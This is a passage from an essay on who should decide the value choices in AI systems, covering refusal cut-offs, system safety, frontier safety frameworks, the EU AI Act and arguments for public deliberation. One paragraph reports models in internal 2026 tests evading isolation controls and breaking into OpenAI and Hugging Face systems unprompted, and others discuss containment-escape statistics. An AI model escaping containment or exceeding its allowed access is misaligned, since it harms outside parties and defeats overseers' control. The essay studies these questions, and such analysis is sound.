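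According to semantic indeterminism, a word means what a community agrees it means. Nurses and police officers might disagree about what counts as "harmful" without either group being wrong. Dobbe and colleagues connect this account with research on algorithmic bias, which has produced many definitions of fairness that developers use to check for equitable outcomes. They object that this only postpones the dispute, since somebody still has to decide whose definition applies.

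According to ontic incomparabilism, the facts do not settle where the boundary lies, so even a person who knew every fact could not find it. On this view, values also cannot be ranked on a single scale. The matching form of feedback is refusal, in which people reject a system outright, as some critics of facial recognition have done. The paper leaves open whether refusal alone can lead to anything more just.

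These pairings are loose. An engineer can learn from people's preferences without believing that harm has an exact boundary, and someone might refuse facial recognition only because it makes too many mistakes. But the pairings still help us notice what a developer has left out. A company that collects only user ratings will learn what its users like but won't hear from people who think the product should not exist.

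Dobbe and colleagues take their own view from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Chang argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable, though neither is better and they are not equal. One way to test for this is to improve one option slightly. If a strict chatbot and a permissive one were equally good, making the strict one a second faster would make it the better choice. But most people torn between them would still be torn after that change, which suggests that the two were not equal.

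Chang calls a choice between such options a hard choice and thinks a person can settle it by committing to one of them. The paper extends the idea to groups whose members have different interests and unequal power. One person's commitment can't settle it for everyone else, so the hard choice becomes political.

### Four stages and a dilemma at each

The paper divides the development of an AI system into four stages, which developers may repeat and take in any order. Each stage has a dilemma, illustrated here with the chatbot.

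| Stage | Dilemma | For the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Sociotechnical specification: deciding what the system is for and whom it serves | Inclusion or resolution | Hear from cleaners, parents and poison specialists, or settle the requirements in time to build something |
| Featurization: deciding what the system can take into account | Leaving out too much or putting in the wrong things | Ignore the rest of the conversation, or guess a person's intentions from their age |
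| Optimization: training and testing | Verification or validation | Check that it refuses above the cut-off, or check that fewer people get hurt |
| Integration: putting the system into use | Exit or voice | Let people switch to another chatbot, or give them a way to change the rule |

Verification normally means checking that engineers built a system to its specification, and validation means checking that the specification described the right thing to build. The paper swaps these two definitions. A chatbot that refuses every request above the 1 per cent threshold and answers all the others passes verification, but it fails validation if frightened parents stop using it and turn to a website with wrong advice.

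Not all of these are dilemmas in the strict sense. A developer can both verify and validate a system, and the paper recommends giving people both exit and voice. But time and money are limited, and one option often cannot make up for the lack of the other. Exit is of little use to someone applying for welfare, as with Amsterdam's Smart Check, because there is no other welfare office to go to. Dobbe and colleagues similarly argue that as people come to depend on a social media platform, leaving gets harder and voice becomes more important.

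The paper's most distinctive idea is that dissent is a form of feedback. This idea comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argues that a democracy learns from dissent that a law is not working and needs changing. When a user rates the chatbot's answer badly, the developer can use the rating to adjust the model without changing what it is supposed to do. A user who objects to the chatbot judging people's intentions at all is challenging the specification, which a star rating can't express. If developers treat such an objection as noise, they miss evidence that their goal may be wrong.

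For this reason Dobbe and colleagues want developers to create ways for people to dissent at every stage, and to keep open the option of not building the system. They do not say how much dissent should stop a project. Nearly every large system has some determined opponents, so a developer who followed the framework would still need a rule for deciding which objections should change the design. The paper also reports no trial of the framework.

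### Whether mathematics could settle it

Dobbe and colleagues claim that mathematical formalism alone cannot resolve this vagueness. Once a developer sets the cut-off at 5 per cent, it is clear what the chatbot will do with a score of 6, so the claim must be that mathematics cannot show that 5 per cent is the right cut-off.

The best counterexample would be a method that calculates what to do from people's uncertainty about values. The paper discusses the philosopher William MacAskill, who has worked on how to act when several moral views seem plausible. A simple version of this approach weights each view by one's confidence in it. For example, a developer might be 40 per cent confident that the right ratio of H to R is 99, and 60 per cent confident that it is 9. The weighted average is 0.4 × 99 + 0.6 × 9 = 45, which gives a cut-off of about 2.2 per cent, so the chatbot would refuse the requests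 with a 5 per cent risk.

But that calculation used R as the unit. The developer could instead use H and average how bad a refusal is, which is 1/99 of H on one view and 1/9 on the other. The average is 0.4 × 1/99 + 0.6 × 1/9, or about 0.071, which gives a cut-off of about 6.6 per cent. The chatbot would answer the same requests. The developer's beliefs are the same in both calculations, and nothing in the mathematics favours either unit. Philosophers have proposed rules for choosing a unit, but someone has to choose among the rules.

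Mathematics can also represent Chang's idea of parity, by allowing every ratio between 9 and 99 instead of picking one. The developer can then rule out a cut-off of 0.5 per cent as too strict and one of 20 per cent as too lax, but everything from 1 to 10 per cent remains open.

So the claim holds for the choice of a cut-off, but for a simpler reason than the theory of vagueness suggests, which is that a calculation can't produce a value judgement unless it starts from one. Epistemicism could still be true, because there could be a correct ratio that nobody has yet found. In the dissertation *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics*, Gilbert (2021) replies that no one can discover such a thing without changing the activities it is supposed to describe. Gilbert's example is the jaywalker, a concept that arose only after cars had changed what roads were for. Similarly, a wrongful refusal does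 more harm once people are used to asking a chatbot instead of ringing a helpline. That is a good reason for a developer to keep revising the number, but the developer can still set one each year.

Dobbe and colleagues conclude that the choice requires deliberation, but that conclusion needs a further argument, as it did with the fairness theorems.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

A cut-off is a setting inside one program, but system safety, an engineering discipline that has dealt with software in dangerous settings for decades, considers the whole system. Nancy Leveson, one of its pioneers, describes safety as a property that emerges when all the parts of a system work together, including the people who use it and the organisations that run it. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) applies this view to AI in response to the International AI Safety Report, which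 96 experts had published the month before.

Dobbe's main complaint is that the report confuses safety with reliability. A component is reliable if it does what it is supposed to do, and engineers can test that on the component alone. Reliability is not enough for safety, because a facial recognition program that never makes mistakes is more dangerous than one that does if someone uses it to persecute a minority. Reliability is not always necessary for safety either. Aviation weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but flying is still safe because crews get new measurements on the way and train for sudden changes.

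On this view, the chatbot's developer should ask how a poisoning happens. Someone has to want to hurt a person, learn a method, obtain the chemicals and use them before anybody notices. A refusal affects only the second step. If a manufacturer changed two products so that they no longer reacted with each other, it would hardly matter where the developer put the cut-off. Deciding what belongs to the system therefore partly decides who has to act. Defining the system as the chatbot alone puts the burden on its developer and the people it refuses, while a wider definition also brings in the manufacturer and the shops.

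Dobbe sees the same problem in the report's discussion of "unintended harm", which focuses on users who did not mean to hurt anyone. Developers who know that a model malfunctions in certain ways can foresee the harm, and Dobbe thinks it is unrealistic to expect ordinary users to catch it.

Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, since nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing where people will use it. That is too strong, because some outcomes, such as a beginner learning to make a biological weapon, are bad in practically any setting, so a developer can require a model not to help with them before knowing who its users will be. Dobbe's argument is stronger for hospitals, courts and welfare offices, where the same answer may be harmless or disastrous depending on what the staff do with it.

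Dobbe also points out that people who "mitigate" a risk have accepted that some of it will remain. Somebody has to decide how much.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The companies that build the most capable AI models mostly decide which dangers to test for and what to do if a model turns out to have dangerous abilities. They publish these decisions in safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It defines severe harm to include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Those figures follow the definition of catastrophic risk in California's law on frontier AI, so in this case legislators set the threshold and the company adopted it.

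The framework has no such figure for probability. OpenAI will not release a model unless the remaining risk is within "acceptable levels", with "appropriate safety margins", but it defines neither phrase. In the chatbot's formula, the company has described H but has not published a cut-off. It has a reasonable excuse, because nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented disaster with much confidence, and a precise limit might give a false impression of control. But without a cut-off, outsiders cannot do even the modest job Lippmann left them, checking whether the insiders follow a settled rule.

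Rudner's argument applies to the way OpenAI handles evidence. The company sorts dangerous abilities into tiers, and staff decide whether a model has reached a new tier by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". They have sometimes treated a model as having reached a tier only because they could not rule it out. This puts the burden of proof on the people who think the model is harmless. The choice is cautious and probably good, but staff could not have derived it from test results alone.

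A group of senior OpenAI staff called the Safety Advisory Group assesses the remaining risk and advises whether a model is "safe enough to deploy", as *Updating our Preparedness Framework* puts it. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can approve or reject this advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI may also ask outside experts and "other stakeholders" for their views, but it does not promise to.

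In September 2026, OpenAI had to apply its rules to a model called Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. This made it the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Whether Astra can do these things is a factual question. OpenAI could still release the model, but it required stronger safeguards, and the company's leaders had to judge whether those were strong enough.

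Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a stricter form of argument called a safety case, which other dangerous industries already use. A safety case uses structured evidence and reasoning to support claims about the risks of a particular activity. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It describes full safety cases as a goal, and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. A good safety case would let a critic see which evidence supports which claim. But if the main claim is that a risk is acceptably low, the writer still has to choose a standard for what is acceptable or be given one.

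In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI urges governments to quickly establish "democratic governance for frontier AI". Its proposals include common rules on transparency and stronger public institutions that test models before release. These would move some decisions from companies to elected governments and their agencies, which is different from asking the public to deliberate.

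The European Union already has a law of this kind, but it leaves much of the same question open. Under the AI Act, companies that supply high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a welfare benefit, must reduce the risks until what remains is acceptable. The Act does not give a number for acceptable risk. It relies heavily on harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. A company that follows these standards can presume it has met the legal requirements they cover. Dobbe and colleagues noted that the original 2021 proposal also let companies work out the technical solutions at their own discretion.

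The people who write these standards may therefore end up deciding what "acceptable" means in practice. Dobbe cites research by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which found that the technology industry was heavily over-represented in the bodies that write them. Companies have much of the relevant expertise, and someone who has never tested a model would struggle to write a test for one. That expertise justifies giving companies a large role in describing how to measure an error rate, but a much smaller one in deciding which error rate a welfare applicant should have to accept.

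Outsiders also find it hard to see how the standards are developed. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho has raised this with the Commission. She made her request in late November 2026, more than two years after the EU published the Act.

The rules for high-risk systems are also late. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that a new regulation gave most of these systems another 16 months, until 2 December 2027, but left their obligations unchanged. Others have until August 2028. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. In *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, European Parliament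 Research expects the Act to take full effect in 2028.

### Which safety questions are factual

A single safety requirement often joins a question that engineers can test to one that they can't:

| Requirement | What engineers can test | What somebody has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot refuses requests above the cut-off | Whether its risk scores are accurate | How much worse a missed harm is than a wrongful refusal |
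| A model moves to a higher risk tier if it gives beginners "meaningful" help with a biological weapon | How much better beginners do with the model than with the tools of 2021 | How much better is "meaningful", and why 2021 is the right comparison |
| A training run stops producing output within 35 seconds of an order | How long the stop takes | How much damage in those 35 seconds would be tolerable |

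The second requirement comes from OpenAI's framework and uses 2021 as its baseline. The choice of baseline determines whether a company is responsible for the total danger or only for what it adds. Public tools have improved a great deal since 2021, so a new model might add little to what anyone can already get and still count as dangerous. If the baseline moved each year, every company could excuse its own model by pointing to its competitors' models.

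Other questions are entirely factual, and the most important is whether a containment measure works. During internal cybersecurity tests in 2026, OpenAI ran models with reduced safeguards to see everything they could do. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. A citizens' assembly could not have determined beforehand whether the isolation would hold, and its members' values would not have affected the answer. Some researchers conclude from problems like this that technical safety has to come before any debate about values.

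OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes the company's current measures: frontier training runs have no live internet access, the company's strongest models keep trying to break the containment, and the 35-second stop is in place. Engineers can check all of these measures. But OpenAI controls the systems and most of the evidence, so outsiders may still be unable to answer a factual question without the company's permission.

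Rudner's problem also arises in containment tests. If a model fails to escape in 100 independent attempts, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that its chance of escaping is below about 3 per cent per attempt. If it fails in 3,000, that limit falls to about 0.1 per cent. Both limits hold outside the tests only if real attempts resemble the tested ones. The company cannot determine from statistics alone whether 0.1 per cent is low enough to begin the next training run, or whether 95 per cent confidence is enough when an escape could harm people outside the company.

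## Judging whether the people affected have a right to decide

The fact that a specification contains a value choice doesn't show that the public has a right to make that choice. An employer who opens the office at eight also makes a value judgement that affects other people, but hardly anyone thinks the town should vote on it. Philosophers have suggested four reasons why the public might have a right to decide: rules that users never accepted may coerce them, developers may dominate the people whose lives they shape, a wider group may make better decisions, and everyone a system affects may have a claim to fair treatment.

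### The assistant that won't buy meat

Suppose an AI assistant does your shopping but refuses to buy meat because its developer thinks eating animals is wrong. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, use this example to ask what could entitle the developer to impose such a rule. Certain knowledge that eating meat is wrong would justify the rule, but reasonable people disagree about whether it is wrong, whether moral questions have answers that hold for everyone, and how anyone could find them. Moral knowledge wouldn't be enough anyway, because an assistant also has to weigh law and manners. Taking discarded food from a supermarket's bin may be morally fine and still illegal, and people who agree on both points can disagree about which matters more.

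Steingrüber and Baum call the result a "justificatory gap". An epistocratic approach takes its rules from moral experts or moral theories, but no expert can close the gap by proving a contested rule correct. Supporters of a democratic approach hope to close it with a political justification. The developer could tell an unhappy customer that everyone the rule affects, including the customer, had a say in it.

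The assistant doesn't order anyone to give up meat. It just doesn't buy any, much as a self-driving car with a built-in speed limit doesn't tell its owner to slow down. Steingrüber and Baum therefore think the main worry is coercion, which restricts people's freedom to act as they want, rather than authority, which is the power to give commands. To get from this worry to a case for democracy, they think a democrat has to show four things:

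1. Developers can coerce users through the rules they give an AI system.
2. This coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic decision would justify it.
4. An epistocratic approach could not prevent it or justify it.

A developer can coerce people indirectly. An abusive partner who restricts what someone can do with their own bank account is coercing them, even though the bank declines the payment. But whether the developer coerces customers through the assistant depends on their alternatives. If they can easily switch to another assistant or walk to the butcher, the developer is no more coercing them than a vegan supermarket coerces its shoppers. That would change if the assistant became the standard way to shop and was very hard to avoid.

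This reply works well for the meat-buying assistant but less well for people who aren't customers. A welfare applicant in Amsterdam could not choose a different fraud model. Having ten chatbots on the market doesn't help a poisoner's victim, because the poisoner will use the most permissive one. Competition lets users avoid a developer's values without protecting anyone else from those users. But the victim isn't complaining that the developer coerced anybody, so the complaint needs a different argument.

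Suppose that people can't do without the assistant. The coercion is then arguably unjustified, because coercing people is normally wrong and nobody is certain enough of the rule to excuse it. But someone who is unsure about morality in general should perhaps also be unsure that coercion is wrong. Steingrüber and Baum suggest that people can be surer of some moral claims than of others. That is plausible, but developers can say the same thing. Nearly everyone is sure that poisoning people is wrong, so a developer doesn't need a vote to justify refusing to help with nerve gas. The argument against coercion therefore applies only to rules on which reasonable people differ, such as the rule about meat or the choice between a 1 per cent and a 10 per cent cut-off.

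Experts might also defend a contested rule without proving it correct, by averaging over several moral views, as MacAskill's approach does. But the result can depend on the unit used to compare those views, and a customer who wanted meat could fairly ask who chose that unit.

A vote would not obviously do better. Every democratic procedure rests on values, such as equal votes or including everyone in a discussion, that some of the people affected may reasonably reject. The choice of procedure can also determine the result. Suppose that 40 of 100 users want the assistant to buy no meat, 35 want it to buy only free-range meat, and 25 want no restriction. If the option with the most votes wins, the assistant buys no meat. If there is a run-off between the top two, and the 25 would rather have some meat than none, free-range meat wins by 60 to 40. The users could vote on the procedure, but they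 would need a procedure for that vote too.

Leaving the decision to experts raises the same problem, because somebody has to choose them. An equal vote may be the easiest starting point to defend to people who disagree but still have to live with the result, since it doesn't require anyone to accept that another person's moral judgement counts for more than their own.

Steingrüber and Baum also worry that people with deep disagreements will agree on too little to guide a system. Everyone might accept that a chatbot should be fair and should not help poisoners, but that would not settle where to set the cut-off. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (2025) similarly argues that it is often unclear whether a system is upholding a written principle, or what it should do when two principles conflict. If developers fill these gaps, they are again imposing their own values. *Principles Do Not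 Apply Themselves* (2026) accepts that someone always has to interpret a principle in particular cases, and recommends making those judgements traceable, consistent and open to criticism.

However, an agreement has to be vague only if it has to be unanimous. A majority can choose 10 per cent over 1 per cent as easily as it can endorse fairness. But nobody can then tell the outvoted minority that they agreed to the rule, only that their votes counted equally. Advocates of democratic deliberation therefore have to choose between a rule that everyone accepts but that settles little and a precise rule that binds people who voted against it.

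Steingrüber and Baum think experts might be able to deal with coercion by themselves, by making sure that people always have several AI systems with different values to choose from. In practice, someone would have to stop one company from taking over the market, which is usually a government's job. A choice of systems also wouldn't help where a rule has to be the same for everyone, as it does when its purpose is to protect outsiders. Steingrüber and Baum favour combining expert judgement with some public participation and safeguards against monopoly, at least in some settings.

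### Domination and equal standing

A company might treat its users well, give them what they want and still have far more power over them than they have over it. *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) argues that this can be unjust even if the results are good. The paper objects to defending democracy only by its results, because that would leave no reason to listen to people if another method produced better ones.

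Wielinga and Buijsman draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who wrote in *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990) that people live under domination if others "can determine without reciprocation the conditions of their action". Young distinguished this from oppression, in which institutions prevent people from developing their abilities or from expressing their experience where others can listen. Wielinga and Buijsman apply the idea of domination to social media feeds and search engines, which shape what millions of people read and how they spend their time. These services are hard to avoid, and users have no comparable control over the companies. Democratic control would make the relationship reciprocal.

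They make the same argument about governments. Research on Dutch municipalities found that civil servants often develop algorithms on their own authority rather than to carry out a policy elected politicians have chosen. Amsterdam's choice of a fairness measure fits this description. Wielinga and Buijsman accept that a system would not dominate citizens if their elected government had ordered it, though it could still oppress a group whose views nobody had taken seriously.

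They also don't think a general law is enough. Suppose a law requires AI-generated content to carry a watermark. That doesn't mean anyone has democratically decided that companies may replace translators with AI as long as the output has a watermark. This is part of their answer to the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who thinks existing democratic institutions make further participation redundant.

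The argument needs a limit, because supermarkets, newspapers and landlords also shape the conditions in which other people act. If all such influence counted as domination, the public would have to govern almost everything. Wielinga and Buijsman say that Young left somewhat open how strong the influence must be. A sensible limit would probably depend on how much a system affects people's lives and how easily they can avoid it. Being able to switch therefore matters here too, although less than it does for coercion, because a user who leaves a social network may lose touch with everyone on it.

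It is also unclear how much reciprocation a vote provides. One voter among millions has almost no control over a developer, and a meat-eater outvoted by vegetarians still lives under conditions that other people set. But each voter has an equal share in the power, which no customer has over a company. Other arrangements can restrain a developer without a vote. Courts can hear appeals, and *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) considers fiduciary duties, like those a trustee owes a beneficiary, for developers of assistants that users come to rely on. These arrangements would protect users against abuse but would not give them a part in choosing the rules.

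Giving everyone a vote might not end domination either. Lin (2024), in *“Democratizing AI” and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, uses Young's later work to explain how injustice can arise without anyone intending it. Engineers use the best data they have, hospitals buy the resulting system, and doctors follow its suggestions. Yet one algorithm used by many American hospitals gave fewer resources to Black patients. A majority that doesn't notice such a problem won't vote to fix it. Lin warns that some ways of democratizing AI could make existing inequalities worse, and that the word "democratizing" discourages people from looking closely.

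Wielinga and Buijsman therefore ask for more than a majority vote. They want affected groups, especially oppressed ones, to have representatives whose views decision-makers give real weight. This differs from the equal say that would answer the charge of coercion. In a referendum where welfare recipients were 5 per cent of the voters, everyone would have an equal say, but the people with most at stake might have no influence.

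Participation can also be exploitative. The philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus says that expecting excluded people to repair the institutions that excluded them is like expecting wheelchair users to become architects. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants, and inviting them more to help govern a system than to do unpaid work on its design. They also think it is unfair to ask people to take part if those people can't do so effectively.

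### An experiment with snacks

Wielinga and Buijsman also appeal to psychological research since the 1970s, which has found that people are more satisfied with a result, even an unfavourable one, if they think the process was fair. It seems to matter a lot whether people have a chance to be heard (voice) and whether the decision-maker is visibly willing to consider their needs (benevolence).

Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, studied this with an algorithm that divides goods. They put 71 people into 23 groups of two to seven to divide drinks, crisps, chocolate and other food that they could keep. Everyone gave points to the items they wanted, and the website Spliddit used an algorithm that looked for the allocation with the highest product of everyone's scores. By that rule, an allocation worth 90, 50 and 30 points to three people beats one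 worth 50 to each, because 135,000 is more than 125,000.

Participants rated the fairness of the results after each of the experiment's three phases. In the first, they saw only the allocation. Forty-four of the 71 people thought their own share was fair or very fair, but only 28 thought the same of the result for the whole group. The researchers then explained how the algorithm worked and showed a table of everyone's points. In the last phase, people tried out other allocations individually before the group discussed the result and decided whether to change it.

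Explaining the algorithm did not make people think the result was fairer. The table had mixed effects. One participant had felt sorry for somebody who got two unappealing items, until the table showed how much he wanted them. Others learned that they had received far fewer points than their neighbours. Being able to change the allocation helped in every group. Only 22 per cent of the groups changed it, but all the groups thought it was fair once they had been able to.

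Wielinga and Buijsman read this as evidence that people value voice and benevolence. They admit that people may instead have tried to improve the allocation, failed, and concluded that the algorithm had done well. The interviews contain support for both readings. Seventeen people mentioned realising that the original allocation might be the best available, 26 mentioned that others had acknowledged them, and 45 mentioned understanding the others' preferences better. Lee and colleagues warn against using these numbers to measure how common each view was.

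The design can't separate the two readings because every group went through the phases in the same order. The final ratings came after an explanation, a table, a private attempt and a conversation. A better test would let some groups talk without being able to change the allocation, and let others change it without talking. The stakes were also low, since the most expensive items cost about $5. An applicant who loses a month's benefits may care much more about the result.

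Feeling that a process is fair is different from having a right to take part in it. In one group, a person wanted to give an item to someone who valued it more, and both were happy with the swap. A third member pointed out that the giver's score would fall sharply, and the group left the allocation unchanged. The group had complete control, but the algorithm's numbers still influenced what its members felt able to do. Some participants also blamed themselves for bad results because they had chosen the points. A company could use a few adjustable settings to make people feel responsible for a system whose main rules they never chose.

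### Whether more people decide better

Someone who cares only about results could still want the public to decide, if the public would decide better. It might, because developers don't know enough about other people's lives. Cooper (2023) argues in *Bridging Deliberative Democracy and Deployment of Societal-Scale Technology* that a small group of experts cannot adequately foresee the risks of a technology that many professions and societies use. Dewey's point that the person wearing the shoe knows best where it pinches applies here to people such as the cleaners who ask the chatbot about chemicals.

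Developers could instead ask the cleaners and then decide for themselves. This is easier than sharing power, and it may work if the developers listen. Amsterdam asked its Participation Council, but didn't end Smart Check until 20 months after the council advised it to stop. If ending it was right, giving the council more power would have saved time and money. But this is one case, and a digital rights expert also advised the city to stop.

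Steingrüber and Baum distinguish the claim that people are typically better off when they have a say from the claim that they would be better off in a particular case. The Amsterdam case could support only the second claim. They add that a democrat who makes the general claim has to explain votes in which people seem to have acted against their own interests, such as the Brexit referendum. A Brexit supporter would dispute that example, and it is hard to use the results of Brexit to settle a disagreement about what counts as a good result.

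Elizabeth Anderson, whose view of dissent influenced Dobbe and colleagues, gives a stronger reason for sharing power in *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006). She discusses the economist Bina Agarwal's research on village groups that managed forests in India and Nepal. Many of the groups excluded women, although women gathered much of the firewood and knew the forest well. Men made rules that left some women without enough fuel, so the women broke them. The men could have asked the women beforehand, but they didn't know what they were missing. On Anderson's account, a good democracy brings in people who know different things, lets them discuss decisions, and corrects the ones that turn out badly. Elections and protest make it harder for those in charge to avoid making those corrections.

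In *Democratic Reason* (2013), the political theorist Hélène Landemore puts more weight on differences in how people think. She draws on a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which problem-solvers take turns improving a solution. The best solvers tended to use similar methods and get stuck in the same places, while a more varied group could keep going. For the chatbot, engineers might keep trying different cut-offs until a cleaner suggests giving a warning without the recipe. Developers could get some of this variety by hiring more widely. Landemore replies that nobody knows in advance whose way of thinking a future problem will need, which is a reason to include everyone, or a random sample if there are too many people.

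The mathematician Abigail Thompson has argued that Hong and Page's theorem is mathematically trivial and doesn't support such conclusions about real groups. The theorem is also hard to apply to values, because all the solvers in the model agree on which of two solutions is better and differ only in how they look for one. Cleaners and toxicologists may agree that the warning is an improvement but disagree about how many wrongful refusals are as bad as one poisoning. In that case, more variety won't help them find the best answer, because they don't share a standard for "best".

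Condorcet's jury theorem, which the French mathematician published in 1785, relies instead on the number of voters. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each voter independently has a 60 per cent chance of choosing it. With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), which gives a total probability of about 65 per cent. The probability is about 75 per cent with 11 voters and 98 per cent with 101, and it approaches 100 per cent as the number of voters grows.

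If each voter has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority of 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time. Independence matters just as much, because if all 101 voters copy the same newspaper, their majority is only as reliable as the newspaper. Deliberation makes independence harder to achieve, since people who discuss a question influence one another. It may raise each person's chance of being right, but the simple theorem fits a secret poll better than a citizens' assembly. Steingrüber and Baum note that the theorem also holds under weaker assumptions, though a democrat would still have to show that those are met in the decision at hand.

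The theorem also applies to experts. If eleven experts are each right 80 per cent of the time, their majority will be right almost 99 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the majority of the 101 ordinary voters.

The theorem also requires a correct answer, and a contested question of value may not have one. Steingrüber and Baum point out that this requirement is in tension with the argument from coercion, which starts from doubt about whether such answers exist. A defender of democracy could reply that a majority will probably find the correct answer if there is one, and that an equal vote is fair if there isn't. But this reply assumes that voters do better than chance on moral questions, which nobody can check without already knowing some of the answers.

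### Fair treatment for people who never chose the system

The poisoner's victim may never have used a chatbot or thought about its design. Gabriel and Keeling (2025) make an argument in *A Matter of Principle?* that covers such people. They criticise two popular views, that an AI system should be aligned with its users' intentions and that it should be aligned with the aim of being helpful, honest and harmless. They think both views are incomplete, because neither gives enough guidance when a system affects several parties. They also think both have the wrong kind of justification, because neither adequately addresses the need to justify a system's behaviour to the people it influences.

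*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes alignment as a relationship between four parties: the AI system, the user, the developer and society. A chatbot can follow somebody's instructions perfectly and still favour one party over another. It favours the user over society if it helps a poisoner, and the developer over the user if it steers worried parents towards the developer's own products.

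Gabriel and Keeling propose aligning AI with principles that come from a fair process. People affected by AI systems will go on disagreeing about values, so they are owed a justification that doesn't depend on accepting someone else's moral outlook, and a fair process could provide one. Gabriel had similarly argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that the central task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, rather than to identify the true moral principles.

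One such process uses the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* explains that this prevents them from favouring themselves. Behind the veil, you would choose the chatbot's cut-off without knowing whether you were the cleaner, the worried parent or the poisoner's victim. This would remove some bias but wouldn't determine the cut-off. The economist John Harsanyi thought people would choose whatever was best on average, which leads back to weighing H against R. Rawls thought they would protect the worst-off person, who here is probably the victim, so they would choose a much stricter cut-off.

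The veil also raises a difficulty for anyone who wants the public to decide, because a philosopher or developer can carry out the thought experiment alone. So people may have a right to fair treatment without having a right to take part. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) discusses the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's answer, that justification requires real discussion with the people affected, who can then object. It also describes a softer version, in which an AI system predicts their counterarguments, and cites evidence that language models still simulate such deliberation poorly on contested moral questions. Better simulations would weaken that practical objection, but they still would not let a welfare applicant reject an argument that the simulation predicted the applicant would accept.

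Fair treatment may not mean equal votes, either. AI & Humanity Lab's *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that draws on the philosopher John Broome, argues that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. An honest welfare applicant who may get a home visit has a stronger claim than a taxpayer who would save a few cents, but there are many more taxpayers, so an equal vote could let their weak claims defeat the strong one. Somebody still has to judge how strong each claim is, though, and people will disagree about that as well. Gabriel and Keeling's argument is therefore most convincing as a demand that developers justify their rules to everyone affected. It needs a further premise, such as Habermas's, to show that those people have a right to decide.

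### Monopoly, compulsory use and state power

The case for a public decision is weakest for a product like the meat-buying assistant in a crowded market. Its users can switch to a competitor, the refusal doesn't much affect anyone else, and a developer's freedom to offer a vegan product also has some value. Users may know things the developer doesn't, but the developer can learn most of them from complaints and lost sales.

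Monopoly changes this. If nearly every shop took orders through one assistant, leaving it would be so hard that its rules would coerce people, and its developer would shape their lives without facing much pressure from them. Breaking up the monopoly might remove the problem without any public vote on meat. But sharing control becomes more attractive where one system has to serve everyone, as with a network whose value depends on everybody using it. Compulsory use has the same effect as monopoly on a smaller scale, since an employee whose company requires a particular assistant can't escape its rules by using another one at home.

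The arguments from coercion and domination apply most strongly to states, because a state can compel people who have nowhere else to go, such as Amsterdam's welfare applicants. Gabriel argued in 2022 that when AI shapes a society's main institutions, it has to meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights and produce fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst-off. But a state also has elections, and someone could reasonably hold that an elected council should choose the fairness measure on the applicants' behalf, although Amsterdam's council hadn't done that either.

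The argument from better decisions depends less on who holds power. It is strongest where the people affected know things that specialists don't, and where everyone can see later whether a decision worked. Hospital scheduling software fits these conditions better than a test of whether a model can escape its containment. The argument also requires that there be something left to choose. In *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, Ohnesorge (2025) objects that philosophers have assumed, without showing, that people can successfully measure a concept in many ways. Amsterdam had a choice of measures, but where only one measure works, the people affected can only accept or reject its use.

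Claims to fair treatment matter most when a system puts people at risk without their consent. If a frontier model escaped during training, it could harm people who had never used it, in countries where its developer has no office. They could not avoid the risk by switching to another product, and many could not vote for the government that regulates the developer.

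## Judging what can be left to engineers, experts and existing institutions

Someone can agree that developers owe fair treatment to everyone their systems affect and still think public deliberation is a poor way to provide it. Surgeons, for example, owe their patients good care without having to let them decide where to cut. If specialists or existing institutions would serve people at least as well as an assembly, convening one would waste people's time.

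### Judging fairness by its results

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) argue that developers should stop designing algorithms to satisfy fairness formulas and look at how the resulting decisions affect people. On that view, Amsterdam's argument over fairness measures might look like a mistake from the start. Their main example is a college that wants both well-prepared students and a diverse class. They prove that several popular fairness criteria would almost always leave such a college with a less prepared and less diverse class than it could have had. One prominent criterion would require it to admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their grades.

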